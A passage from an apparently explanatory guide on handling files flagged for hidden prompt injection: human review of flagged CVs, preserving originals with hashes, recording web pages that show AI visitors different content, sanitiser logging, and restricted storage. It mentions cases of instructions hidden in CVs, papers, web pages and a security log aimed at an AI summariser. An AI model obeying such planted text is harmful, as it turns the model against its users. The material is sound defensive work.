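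A person should make any decision that counts against the sender. Barach recommends sending flagged CVs to a human reviewer instead of rejecting them, partly because unusual formatting may come from the applicant's software or template. Even a confirmed injection doesn't prove who wrote it. One reviewer rejected a NeurIPS paper over a hidden prompt, then learned that the conference had inserted it. Whoever checks a flagged document needs to see the page image, the hidden text and its location side by side, with the hidden text clearly labelled as untrusted.

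### Keeping the original as evidence

An application should save each flagged file exactly as it arrived, before any program cleans or converts it. Conversion destroys the evidence of how someone hid the text, and forwarding an email can change its headers and formatting. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, lets an investigator confirm later that the copy has not changed.

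For a web page, the record should include the server's response, the style files, a screenshot and the time. Downloading the page again may not reproduce the finding, because a site can show AI visitors something different from what it shows people, or remove the text within days. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* fetches every flagged page again days later. If the second copy doesn't contain the hidden text, the first may be the only evidence of it.

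The log should also record the extracted text, the cleaned text, the summary, the result of each check and the version of every program and model. With these, a developer can tell whether the parser, the sanitiser or the support check failed. DOMPurify keeps a list of what it removed, but Cure53 advises against using that list for security decisions. Barach's sanitiser leaves a visible marker where it deletes a suspicious phrase, which makes the deletion easy to find. The marker should be a fixed label that contains none of the deleted words.

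Hidden instructions remain dangerous in storage. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes an experiment in which a simulated attacker planted an instruction in a network security log to reach an AI system that summarises such logs. The originals and any removed text should therefore be kept in a restricted store that AI assistants and search tools don't read. The ordinary log should hold only a reference number, the carrier and the action taken. Restricted access also protects the people whose CVs and emails are in the store, and a fixed deletion date limits how long the organisation holds their data.
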